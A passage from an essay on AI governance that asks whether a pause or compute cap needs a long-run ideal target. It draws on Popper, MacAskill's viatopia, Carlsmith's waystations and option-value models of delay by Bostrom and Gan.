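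Suppose a local reform would certainly bring a gain of 10 but would put an ideal with a gain of 100 out of reach. A reformer is 50% confident that she has identified the right institutions. If she has, she is 50% confident that people could reach them, and if they could, 30% confident that her preferred step leads there. Her chance of success is therefore 7.5%, which gives pursuing the ideal an expected gain of 7.5, so she should take the certain 10.

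If the ideal were worth 1,000, pursuing it would make sense at the same odds. People who expect AI to transform the whole future of humanity often use values this large. But they must then also assign larger losses to the disasters that a mistaken ideal could bring, and the reformer in this example is more likely than not to be mistaken.

The better reply to Gaus and Wiens is that people can predict some outcomes better than others. Barrett grants that people can sometimes tell whether a step will help or hinder a distant aim, and he asks only whether they can tell well enough to justify giving up a surer gain. The trap in the compute example closes within about three years and involves quantities that researchers can measure, so it is much easier to predict than which constitution would suit a world with superintelligence. The epistemic objection therefore leaves reformers with good reason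 to look a few steps ahead, but with less reason to give up present safety for a goal for the year 2100.

### Popper's piecemeal engineering

Long before Rawls wrote, Karl Popper drew a practical lesson from this kind of ignorance in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineering, which begins with a blueprint for the whole of society, with piecemeal engineering, which fights the most urgent evils. He thought people could agree on what was wrong more easily than on the ideal. They could also judge a plan for one institution, such as unemployment insurance, and fix it easily if it failed. A government that changed everything at once could not tell which change had caused which result. Popper's piecemeal reformer may still hope that humanity will one day reach a perfect state, as long as the method doesn't depend on it.

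An international compute cap follows only half of Popper's advice, because it targets a particular evil but would restrain an entire industry across much of the world. His method also assumes that people survive their mistakes. A badly designed insurance scheme wastes money until somebody fixes it, but if states lift a cap too early and superintelligence escapes human control, they may not get a second attempt. Popper's reasons for favouring small, correctable steps therefore also support looking further ahead whenever a step cannot be undone.

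Hendrix takes a position between Popper and Simmons. He accepts that the ideal has logical priority, because it determines what counts as progress, but he denies that reformers must work it out first. They may do best to begin with injustices they already know how to fight. Hendrix also thinks they need a theory of power to predict where resistance will be strongest. A follower of John Stuart Mill would expect it to come mainly from unexamined inherited ideas, while a follower of Marx would expect it to come mainly from economic organisation.

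For AI, these theories imply different first steps. If mistaken ideas are the main obstacle to later safety rules, a pause that gives people time to learn could make those rules easier to pass. If the wealth of the AI companies is the main obstacle, a weak measure that lets them keep growing could make later rules harder to pass, even while it reduces danger. A campaigner can investigate which obstacle is the main one without deciding what an ideal society would be like.

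### An aim that changes on the way

Popper raised another difficulty, now called the moving-target objection. Reform takes a long time, and people may change their minds about the ideal before they reach it. The steps they have already taken may then lead away from the new aim, and if they change course, the same thing may happen again. The ideal can also change without anyone having been wrong about it, because which institutions best serve a principle depends on circumstances. The best way to share income fairly in a society where most adults work for wages may be a poor one where AI does most of the work.

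Barrett adds that people may get stuck, since transitional complexity applies to mistaken steps as well as to good ones. David Schmidtz also raises the moving-target objection, but he doesn't reject ideals altogether. In *Ideal Theory for a Political World* (2016), he holds that philosophers had by then settled that nobody opposes being idealistic or realistic as such, and that the remaining task was to say what makes one attempt to articulate ideals better than another. He prefers ideals that people form by soberly assessing their present problems. People can revise such an ideal when their problems change, without having to regret the loss of the old one.

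Defenders of a long-run target have responded by proposing less demanding versions of it. Berg argues that an ideal can be incomplete, describing only some features that any just society would have. Carroll later defended a provisional target, arguing that reformers should pursue their best current guess and revise it when circumstances change.

Barrett thinks that anyone who gives either reply concedes the point. Nobody needs ideal theory to discover the obvious features of a just society, such as the absence of slavery. The less obvious features depend on the rest of the ideal, so an incomplete theory can't establish them. For instance, if it is impossible to remove all inequality, the best society that people can reach may include programmes to compensate for unequal backgrounds, even though one might suppose that a just society would have none. Admitting that a provisional target will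 probably change does not give anyone a reason to make sacrifices for it.

That answer is convincing when the sacrifice is large, but less so when people can easily turn back. People who expect to revise their target may still sensibly take a step towards it if the step also leads towards most of the likely alternatives. A government that paused large training runs because it provisionally favoured supervised superintelligence later would lose little by changing its mind. If it dismantled its chip factories because it had provisionally decided that nobody should ever build superintelligence, changing its mind would be very expensive. Barrett himself would give an ideal mild weight, mostly to break ties, and would rather make society better at improving itself than steer it towards any particular ideal.

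### Testing the objection on AI forecasts

Gaus supports his case with research on political forecasting. The best forecasters sometimes do surprisingly well at five or ten years, but much beyond that they do little better than chance. The recent record in AI suggests that even 18 months can be too far ahead to forecast reliably.

Todd compared forecasts from that period with what happened, and found that progress had been faster than almost everyone expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, though only slightly. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and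 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that forecasts were too high when he looks at work instead of benchmarks. He uses figures from inside AI companies on the longest tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. These were about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and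 41 times too long for Google, and the estimate in the scenario *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too long. So forecasters can't correct their errors just by expecting everything sooner.

The more a long-run target relies on dates, the more this damages it. A plan that schedules which institutions to build before superintelligence arrives in thirty years looks fragile when experts seem to have misjudged a mathematical milestone by almost three decades. A plan to have reliable methods of control before anyone builds superintelligence does not depend on a particular year, so a surprise about the speed of progress changes its urgency more than its content. Todd's record is also about what AI can do, so it provides little direct evidence about which institutions are just. But knowing which institutions will suit a world transformed by AI requires predicting the AI as well.

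Fast and surprising AI progress weakens slow, step-by-step adjustment as well as detailed long-run plans. Popper's reformer makes a change, watches the result and corrects it before the next problem arrives. But an international body that met once a year, the minimum in Miotti's draft treaty, could have seen a score of 40% on FrontierMath at one meeting and 94% at the next. Rules based on forecasts at the time of the first meeting would have been out of date before the second. Reformers who rely on adjustment need reviews that a change in capabilities can trigger, or limits strict enough to leave room for error between reviews.

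Todd's experience offers some hope that forecasters can learn. He had given too much weight to the chance that a recent acceleration would fade, and he had misread how benchmark scores grow. After he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, his forecasts became more accurate. AI may also help. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026.

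Ordinary forecasting questions are about what will happen, but reformers need to know what will happen if they take a particular step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions. Experts there thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them. Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether the step caused the outcome. For example, states might adopt a compute cap just when efficiency research was already speeding up, and a forecaster could correctly predict that the two would occur together without knowing whether the cap had contributed to the speedup. Simmons's reformer needs the causal answer to choose a path to the summit, and Popper's needs it to find out whether a repair would do more harm than good.

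## Aims that stop short of an ideal society

A reformer who distrusts both detailed plans for an ideal society and fixing problems one at a time can adopt an intermediate aim, which lets people choose among good futures later. If such an aim is workable, critics of a compute cap could ask the cap's supporters for a long-run target without asking them to describe the society of 2100.

### Viatopia

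The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research nonprofit Forethought, calls this kind of aim "viatopia". *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines it as a halfway stage at which society is already heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what career to choose, and to higher ground, which lost explorers should climb to even if they don't yet know where to go.

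MacAskill argues against utopianism on historical grounds. Since Plato, writers have described perfect societies that later readers found dystopian, and he expects our descendants to find any utopia we design today abhorrent. He has more sympathy for solving urgent problems one by one, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism and Popper called piecemeal engineering. But he thinks superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and that this method gives no way to rank them. People might then take early benefits at the expense of the long run.

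This is a little unfair to Popper, who told reformers to start with the most urgent evils. When MacAskill made the argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin replied that AI that might soon kill everyone is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate than poverty or disease, and that protopianism gives no way to judge which matters more. But people can compare dangers by likelihood and number of victims without any picture of the future. MacAskill's argument is stronger for gradual changes, such as the entrenchment of an authoritarian government, which may not seem urgent until it is too late to reverse them.

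MacAskill adapts an idea from Rawls to describe viatopia without specifying what kind of society it should lead to. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" would benefit a society whatever future its members aim for. He suggests material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk.

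MacAskill adds a provisional list of conditions that would help a society steer. Many futures should remain possible, and people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should tend to win, and collective decisions should help people achieve what they value. The institutions that secure these conditions should be hard to overturn.

David Mathers, replying to MacAskill on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The list is a partial answer, since almost any goal is easier to reach without a war. But Mathers noticed that it leaves out the concentration of power and wealth. In the interview, recorded a month later, MacAskill said he strongly favours spreading power widely, but acknowledged that many people who worry about extinction would rather concentrate it so that fewer actors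 can build something lethal. Two supporters of viatopia could therefore want very different compute caps, one under a single strong authority and the other under many governments that check each other.

### The 50% threshold

MacAskill also defines a viatopia technically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign to them. A best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so someone who objects to benevolent dictators can give a low score to any future that one imposed.

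Suppose the best feasible outcome scores 100 and extinction scores 0. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth 5 has an expected value of 56, so it counts as a viatopia. A society with a 45% chance of extinction and a 55% chance of a future worth 95 also counts, since its expected value is about 52, but it lacks the very low catastrophic risk on MacAskill's list. A society certain to reach a future worth 50 counts too, although it has no chance of a near-best one.

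MacAskill offers another version for people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. These three societies would probably not meet both requirements.

The present world is far below the 50% threshold on MacAskill's own estimates. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives humanity more than an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover this century, but expects the surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the world scores 8 out of 100. A pause that removed all risk of catastrophe would raise the score by 2 points, to 10. Making the surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it by 72 points, to 80. MacAskill concludes that the problem of a poor surviving future is 36 times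 larger in scale than the risk of catastrophe, though he admits that it may be much harder to make progress on.

These figures explain why he wants AI policy to have more than a purpose, but they don't show that a pause without a target is unjustified. Removing a 20% chance of extinction or AI takeover would be an enormous achievement even if the surviving world remained mediocre. The threshold also makes the ideal a benchmark again, because nobody can tell whether a society has reached half of the best feasible value without some idea of what that value is. In practice, a government would have to rely on the list of goods.

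### Existential security and the long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a sequence of aims that begins with "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster is low and stays low. The risk has to stay low because small risks accumulate. If the risk were 1% per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries, while at 0.1% the chance would be about 90%. A compute cap might reduce the risk for a decade without bringing existential security, which needs institutions that keep working as technologies and governments change.

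MacAskill has also promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the best society would be before they commit themselves to it. He now regards it as only one form that viatopia might take. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on others.

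Wei Dai, in another reply to MacAskill, doubts that reflection would produce agreement. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and Dai thinks most of them lack the ability or philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. Dai thinks agreement would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

MacAskill shares some of this pessimism. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that people may refuse to reflect, start from bad intuitions, or accept a moral argument but not act on it. He puts more hope in compromise between groups that want different things. For example, people who care mostly about the Earth could look after it while others settled distant stars, and both groups might get nearly everything they wanted. His greatest worry about such bargains is that they would reward blackmail.

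Waiting also makes some agreements harder to reach. Fin Moorhouse points out in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* that some beneficial deals depend on both sides not knowing the future. For instance, two countries that don't know which will lead in AI might agree now to share the gains, but the leader would have less reason to agree once it knew it was ahead. Drafters of a compute cap may therefore want to settle at the start how states will share the benefits of AI, even if they leave most other questions open.

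### Waystations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith aims more narrowly to keep humanity from losing control of AI. Ideally, people would also gain the main benefits of superintelligence, but he would give up some of them if necessary. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he identifies three capacities this aim requires: making more capable AI safe, judging how dangerous the next development would be, and holding back when it is too dangerous. He compares these to what explorers need in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime: a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the self-control to stand still until the way is clear.

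A "waystation" is a milestone that planners can aim for on the way to one of these outcomes. Carlsmith's examples include a global pause, AI systems that can safely do alignment research, a much better ability to see what happens inside AI systems, and whole brain emulation, which reproduces a human mind in software. As he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a global pause first and then enhanced human researchers. The enhancement could take a long time, which is one reason to pause.

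Carlsmith accepts that reaching a waystation leaves open where to go next, but he says a good one makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. On this view, supporters of a pause could answer Hahn, who asked what a pause was toward, by explaining which of the three capacities would improve during it, and how. A pause would be a good waystation if researchers used it to develop reliable tests for dangerous goals in AI, but a poor one if safety researchers lost their funding and their access to strong models. Even so, a pause may be justified before anyone has found a way to make these improvements.

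### Making society better at improving

Barrett rejects an ideal society as a target, but he thinks reformers who address only immediate problems neglect long-term justice. In *Social Reform in a Complex World*, he recommends reforms that make society more "progressive", meaning better at improving itself. He says reformers should consider how much they would learn from a policy and how easily they could reverse it.

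A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, helps keep options open. So does reducing the number of bodies that can block a change. Constitutional clauses that nobody may amend have the opposite effect, as do policies that create powerful groups with a stake in keeping those policies.

Barrett's approach can favour a goal that couldn't be ideal. A doctor might have to choose between a drug with a small chance of curing a patient completely but a high chance of serious side effects, and one that can't cure the patient but will very likely help a good deal. The second is usually the better choice. Likewise, a country whose regions try different institutions will never be perfectly just, because some regions will choose unjust ones. But it may still improve more over time than a country that commits to its best guess about the ideal.

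Knowledge and flexibility can also serve bad ends, since the flexibility that lets a government easily correct a mistake also lets it abolish a useful protection. Barrett therefore wants institutions to stabilise solutions that work and leave room to experiment elsewhere. Regional experiments are poorly suited to superintelligence, because one failure could kill people everywhere. His approach would fit AI better if states applied a common cap to the most dangerous training runs and tried different rules for everything else.

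Unlike viatopia, Barrett's aim has no threshold. A government can see that a cap with a review clause is easier to correct than a permanent cap, and it doesn't need to estimate how close either would bring the world to the best feasible future. Popper's moving-target objection is also weaker against this aim, because the ability to correct mistakes remains useful when people change their minds about the ideal.

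### Temporary commitments and a slower intelligence explosion

MacAskill's practical proposals in *Better Futures* are similar to Barrett's. He worries that advanced AI could enforce a law or treaty indefinitely, so he wants major new laws and institutions to be "explicitly temporary", lapsing unless legislators or states reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living.

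MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. This is evidence that states can cooperate before they settle on a final arrangement, although the satellite network posed no risk of extinction.

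The period could be 20 years, or it could depend on how much computation people have done since the law began. For example, a law could expire once people had done 20 times this year's computation. If the world's computation doubled every year, that law would lapse during its fifth year. Measuring the period by computation would bring reviews forward when AI use was growing quickly.

MacAskill concedes that governments may spend huge resources competing for influence when an agreement comes up for renewal. A more serious danger for a compute cap is that one failed negotiation could end it while the risk is as high as ever. The drafters could instead require a review on a fixed date but keep the cap in force until the parties agree on a replacement.

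MacAskill also wants to slow the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. This could delay many major decisions at once. Each country might fear that its rivals would race ahead, and software research is hard to police. But American and Chinese leaders both have reason to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, and each government could probably detect cheating by the other.

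States could agree to build only a certain number of chips or power stations each year, or require safety tests for any AI used in AI research. A country or coalition with a large lead could also slow down by itself without falling behind. But MacAskill warns that slowing down this way could leave one extremely powerful entity in charge, so a measure meant to preserve options might eliminate most of them.

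Despite this, MacAskill does not campaign for a pause now. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supported slowing or pausing once AI is automating AI research. Researchers could then study the systems that come just before the most dangerous ones, and AI could help. He thinks stopping new training runs earlier would do harm, because less scrupulous companies would catch up with the leaders and everyone could stockpile chips. If the stock doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times as many chips available for an intelligence explosion. Limits on compute seem more promising to him, but he thinks other safety rules would be cheaper and much more likely to pass.

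These objections concern the pause's timing, side effects and political prospects, not its lack of a long-run target. Someone who believed that AI had already begun to automate AI research could agree with most of MacAskill's reasoning and still support a pause today.

His own proposal for that moment also puts the restriction before agreement on a goal. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026), MacAskill suggests that the United States commit to a one-month pause once AI passes a set of technical benchmarks and a panel of experts confirms it. During that month, the United States would convene an international meeting on how to govern what follows.

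### Abundance sooner or safety first

MacAskill uses the choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down to show why people need an aim like viatopia. Faster progress could cure diseases and create wealth sooner, while slower progress would leave more time for safety. But his list for viatopia includes both material abundance and very low catastrophic risk, so a government can't choose a pace without deciding how much weight to give each.

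Suppose waiting ten years would reduce the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, and a surviving future would be worth 50 out of 100 either way. Waiting would raise the expected value from 40 to 45, and ten lost years are negligible in a history that may last many millennia. The technical definition of viatopia therefore favours waiting, but only because it counts the whole of history.

Someone who cares only about people alive today would calculate differently. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk by ten percentage points would save about 800 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so if faster AI could have prevented all those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million deaths. Waiting would still be better, but not if it reduced the risk by only five points, which would save 400 million lives. Two governments could endorse every item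 on MacAskill's list and reach opposite decisions because they disagreed about how much weight to give future generations.

In the interview, MacAskill said that avoiding getting permanently stuck in a bad future may matter more than getting the benefits quickly. People can still enjoy abundance if it comes later, but they can't recover from extinction. Economists' models of option value formalize this reasoning. But slowing down can also have permanent effects if the authority that enforces it becomes a lasting dictatorship.

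Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project advocates a temporary pause by the United States and China, presents the pause as a way to achieve abundance. He told Semafor that anyone who wants the benefits of growth needs to avoid the risks. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but a patient with five years to live could lose everything from a ten-year pause.

Wiblin asked whether viatopia was "slightly vacuous", and MacAskill replied that he had designed it as a framework for organising thought. The framework is most useful for rejecting options and settling details. A government that wanted to keep many futures open would not hand control to an AI committed to one moral theory. If two caps reduced danger equally, it would also prefer the one that was easier to review and gave no single official control over everyone's computing power. An intermediate aim like this helps more with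 designing a cap than with deciding whether to have one.

### Who would adopt the aim

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that MacAskill writes about what "we" should aim for when no such "we" exists. The reader argued that if people could have a productive discussion about where to go, they would already have had it, and that even the more enlightened agree on almost nothing important. This is a serious problem for any plan that waits for humanity to agree on its values, but smaller groups can still act. For example, states negotiating a compute cap can include a review clause, whatever the rest of the world thinks about viatopia.

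MacAskill accepts a comparison with the US Constitutional Convention. As he remembers it, about 40 people debated there for three months and agreed on a set of procedures. They didn't need to agree on what America should eventually become. But they spoke for only a small part of the population, and their constitution left slavery in place. Procedures that leave the future open can still be very unjust to people who had no part in choosing them.

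Simon, a commenter replying to MacAskill, thinks competitive markets may be the best route to viatopia. Governments would prevent monopolies and tax activities that harm others, and a good future would emerge without anyone having to design it. Simon cites economic theorems about markets without monopolies or untaxed harms to others.

Ord answered that the first of these theorems guarantees only that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off, which can be true while billions of people live in poverty. The second theorem shows that markets can reach the best outcome after a suitable transfer of wealth, but the transfer may be responsible for most of that result. Simon agreed that redistribution was important.

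Simon's proposal could also restrict AI severely. Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and the government values each life at only $1 million. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $8 trillion. No company could pay that, so the tax would effectively ban the run. The government could set this tax without knowing what kind of society the market would eventually produce.

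## Formal models of delaying an irreversible step

Economists have models for deciding when to take an irreversible step. They first developed these models for choices such as whether to clear a forest. The models are a fairly exact test of the strong form of the thesis, because anyone who builds one has to list everything the decision depends on. If nobody could justify a delay without a long-run target, the target would have to be on that list.

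### The value of waiting for information

The theory goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work Claude Henry published the same year. As Narain, Hanemann and Fisher's *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) summarises the result, someone facing an all-or-nothing choice has a reason to delay if she is unsure of the benefits, can't reverse the step, and may learn more before she has to choose again. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

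The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could turn into farmland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing it now brings crops worth 50 now and 50 later, for a total of 100. The standing forest is worth 20 now. Later it will be worth 150 if biologists discover something valuable in it and 10 if they don't, with equal probability. Promising to keep it forever is therefore also worth 100, which is 20 now plus an average of 80 later.

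Waiting is better than either. The owner gets 20 now, and later she keeps the forest if it is worth 150 and clears it for 50 if it isn't. On average that comes to 120, so the option value is 20. She doesn't have to dislike risk, but she must be able to act on what the biologists find. If they were never going to learn the forest's value, waiting would be worth no more than 100.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, states the general rule that a decision-maker should act at once only if the advantage of acting now over never acting exceeds the full value of waiting. That value includes what she gains from better information and from still being able to act later. To apply the rule, she needs a number for how good things will be under each combination of what she does now, what she learns and what she does next. She doesn't need to have decided whether the land should end up as forest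 or farmland, and she waits because she hasn't decided. The numbers give her a standard of value and, as in Sen's comparisons, none of the situations she scores has to be ideal.

The theory fits AI imperfectly. Launching superintelligence may be close to an all-or-nothing choice, but a compute cap can be set at any level. Some economists have argued that the case for delay often fails when choices are continuous, though Narain and colleagues reply that the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. A more serious problem is that in these models, information arrives over time whatever the decision-maker does. AI researchers learn partly by experimenting on strong AI systems, so a pause that stopped those experiments could also stop much of the learning.

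Waiting can also do permanent harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The OECD chapter notes that a government that delays climate policy avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse. An AI pause may prevent extinction, but people will die during it whom better medicine could have saved. The theory therefore doesn't automatically favour caution, and someone still has to compare the two losses.

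### A pause in numbers

Suppose that a future in which superintelligence arrives safely scores 100 and a catastrophe scores 0. All figures here are illustrative. Proceeding now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 90. A pause cuts the risk to 7% but loses 2 points by delaying the benefits, so it is worth 93 minus 2, or 91, which is one point more than proceeding. A government could make this comparison without saying who would own the AI or how people would live alongside it.

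Now suppose the pause also makes the later world slightly worse, perhaps because the agency that enforces it keeps powers it should have given up. If the later world is worth 98 instead of 100, the pause is worth 0.93 × 98 − 2, or 89.14, and proceeding is better. A permanent loss of just over 1% is enough to change the answer, which quantifies the worry about transitional complexity.

Alternatively, the later world may still be worth 100, but the pause may never end. If a permanent halt is worth 60, a 1/31 chance (about 3%) that the pause becomes permanent lowers its expected value from 91 to 90, which removes its advantage. A reliable way of ending the pause would help the government here, but a better picture of the good society wouldn't. A 3% chance is plausible, since governments have sometimes kept temporary restrictions long past their term.

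The margins are thin because this pause reduces the risk so little. A pause that cut the risk from 10% to 2% would be worth 96, and it would still be worthwhile if the chance of it becoming permanent were below one in six.

A pause can also be worth having because it may lead to a permanent halt. Suppose that the 10% reflects ignorance about one particular system, which is either certain to cause a catastrophe or perfectly safe. A year of testing would reveal which, without making the system safer. If the government launches the system when it passes and halts permanently when it fails, the pause is worth 90 + 6 − 2, or 94. If it would launch regardless of the results, the pause is worth only 88. The value of a pause that might become permanent therefore depends on whether the halt would come from evidence or simply because the pause was never lifted.

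### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published two analyses of how long to delay, which seem to support opposite conclusions. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. Even on a cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives, because its stars are burning unused. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years forfeits less than 1% of the time available, while extinction forfeits all of it.

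Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Given a choice between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any extinction risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

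Few people face that choice, because most supporters of a pause want to launch later or at least to decide later. Bostrom's next model therefore lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Bostrom sets the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, m₀ and m₁, at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

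If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay before launch, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is zero for an initial risk of 5%, eight months for 20%, and 9.4 years for 50%. If the work halves a 50% risk every year, the best delay falls to 3.9 years because most of the work is soon done. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year, it is best to launch at once because waiting gains too little.

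That last answer depends heavily on values, even when the facts about AI stay the same. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the distant centuries matter less and the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, it returns to zero. Discounting also matters in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under extinction risk. In one version, the long-run risk looks almost negligible, but a planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, particularly if she discounts the future only slightly.

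### Whose interests count

Under the formula, the best delay depends on how long a person has left to live. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is a little under four months for someone with 10 years left, 9.4 years for someone with 40, and 12.7 years for someone with 60. These figures are only illustrative, but Bostrom also concludes more generally that people who are old, sick or poor should usually want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore tends to shorten the best delay.

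Counting future generations makes the best delay much longer. If humanity could last a billion years, safety work continues at the same pace, and nothing else threatens civilisation in the meantime, the best delay is about 170 years. The blogger Scott Alexander, among others, rejects the assumption that such a long wait would be safe. Any other yearly risk of extinction would shorten the best delay.

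The best delay in this example ranges from four months to 170 years, even though everyone shares the aim of launching superintelligence once it is safe enough. As with MacAskill's viatopia, a shared aim doesn't determine how much weight each group should get.

People alive now may also care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this is roughly cancelled out by younger people wanting their parents to live to see the benefits. His reply doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, which under Bostrom's formula gives him a reason to want superintelligence sooner than the average person does, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

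### When to pause

Bostrom also doubts that safety research will progress at a constant rate. Like MacAskill, he thinks researchers will learn more once they have very advanced systems to study and to help them. He expects rapid gains for weeks or months after a system capable of superintelligence exists, then slower gains. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In some, the best plan even includes speeding up the earlier stage.

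He adds safety tests to one version of the model. The decision-maker does not initially know whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and she runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth. More dangerous systems fail these tests more often. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so the model produces an exit condition rather than a fixed launch date.

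Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the timing more closely by modelling an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He takes the central judgement from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development continues at full speed. Pausing for 12 months at the start, and moving the computing power used for AI research into safety research, reduces this to 15%. Many forecasters would start from a much lower figure than 75%.

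The early pause works well in Gan's model because what researchers learn from the first systems also protects people from later ones, while each month spent with a stronger system is more dangerous. Waiting is better mainly when stronger models make safety research much more productive and the early lessons also lose much of their value. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months, but waiting only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%. A government would need to know how well safety research carries over from one generation of AI to the next to choose between Gan's early pause and Bostrom's late one, but it wouldn't need to know what society to build afterwards.

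### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Most of Gan's paper concerns a government that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and not to let AI development fall more than 12 months behind schedule, since a longer delay might let a rival country catch up. The first promise gives the measure a purpose and the second limits how long it can delay development, but neither describes an end-state.

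The government may be unable to keep both promises. Without any safety research, the final system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With all available computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 34 months, and the government has to break one of its promises.

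Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. A government that made both promises would be wise to say in advance which one takes priority if the research makes less progress than hoped. Otherwise it might have to decide when a dangerous system is almost finished and a rival is close behind.

Gan assumes that the company obeys the rules, and he leaves the rival's own behaviour out of the model. Bostrom's calculations similarly treat the launch date as something people can choose. He lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects, the authority enforcing the pause might become totalitarian, or a brief moratorium might become permanent. Any of these could change the value of the later world or the chance of reaching it. In the worked example, a change of 1% in that value or 3% in that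 chance was enough to reverse the decision. Partly for this reason, Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

A calculation of average life expectancy also cannot establish who may take the risk. Bostrom compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery, which a patient can consent to, but a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who refuse. Even if the launch would lengthen the average life, it would take a further argument to show that the company may impose the risk on them.

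### Rankings that need no choice of end-state

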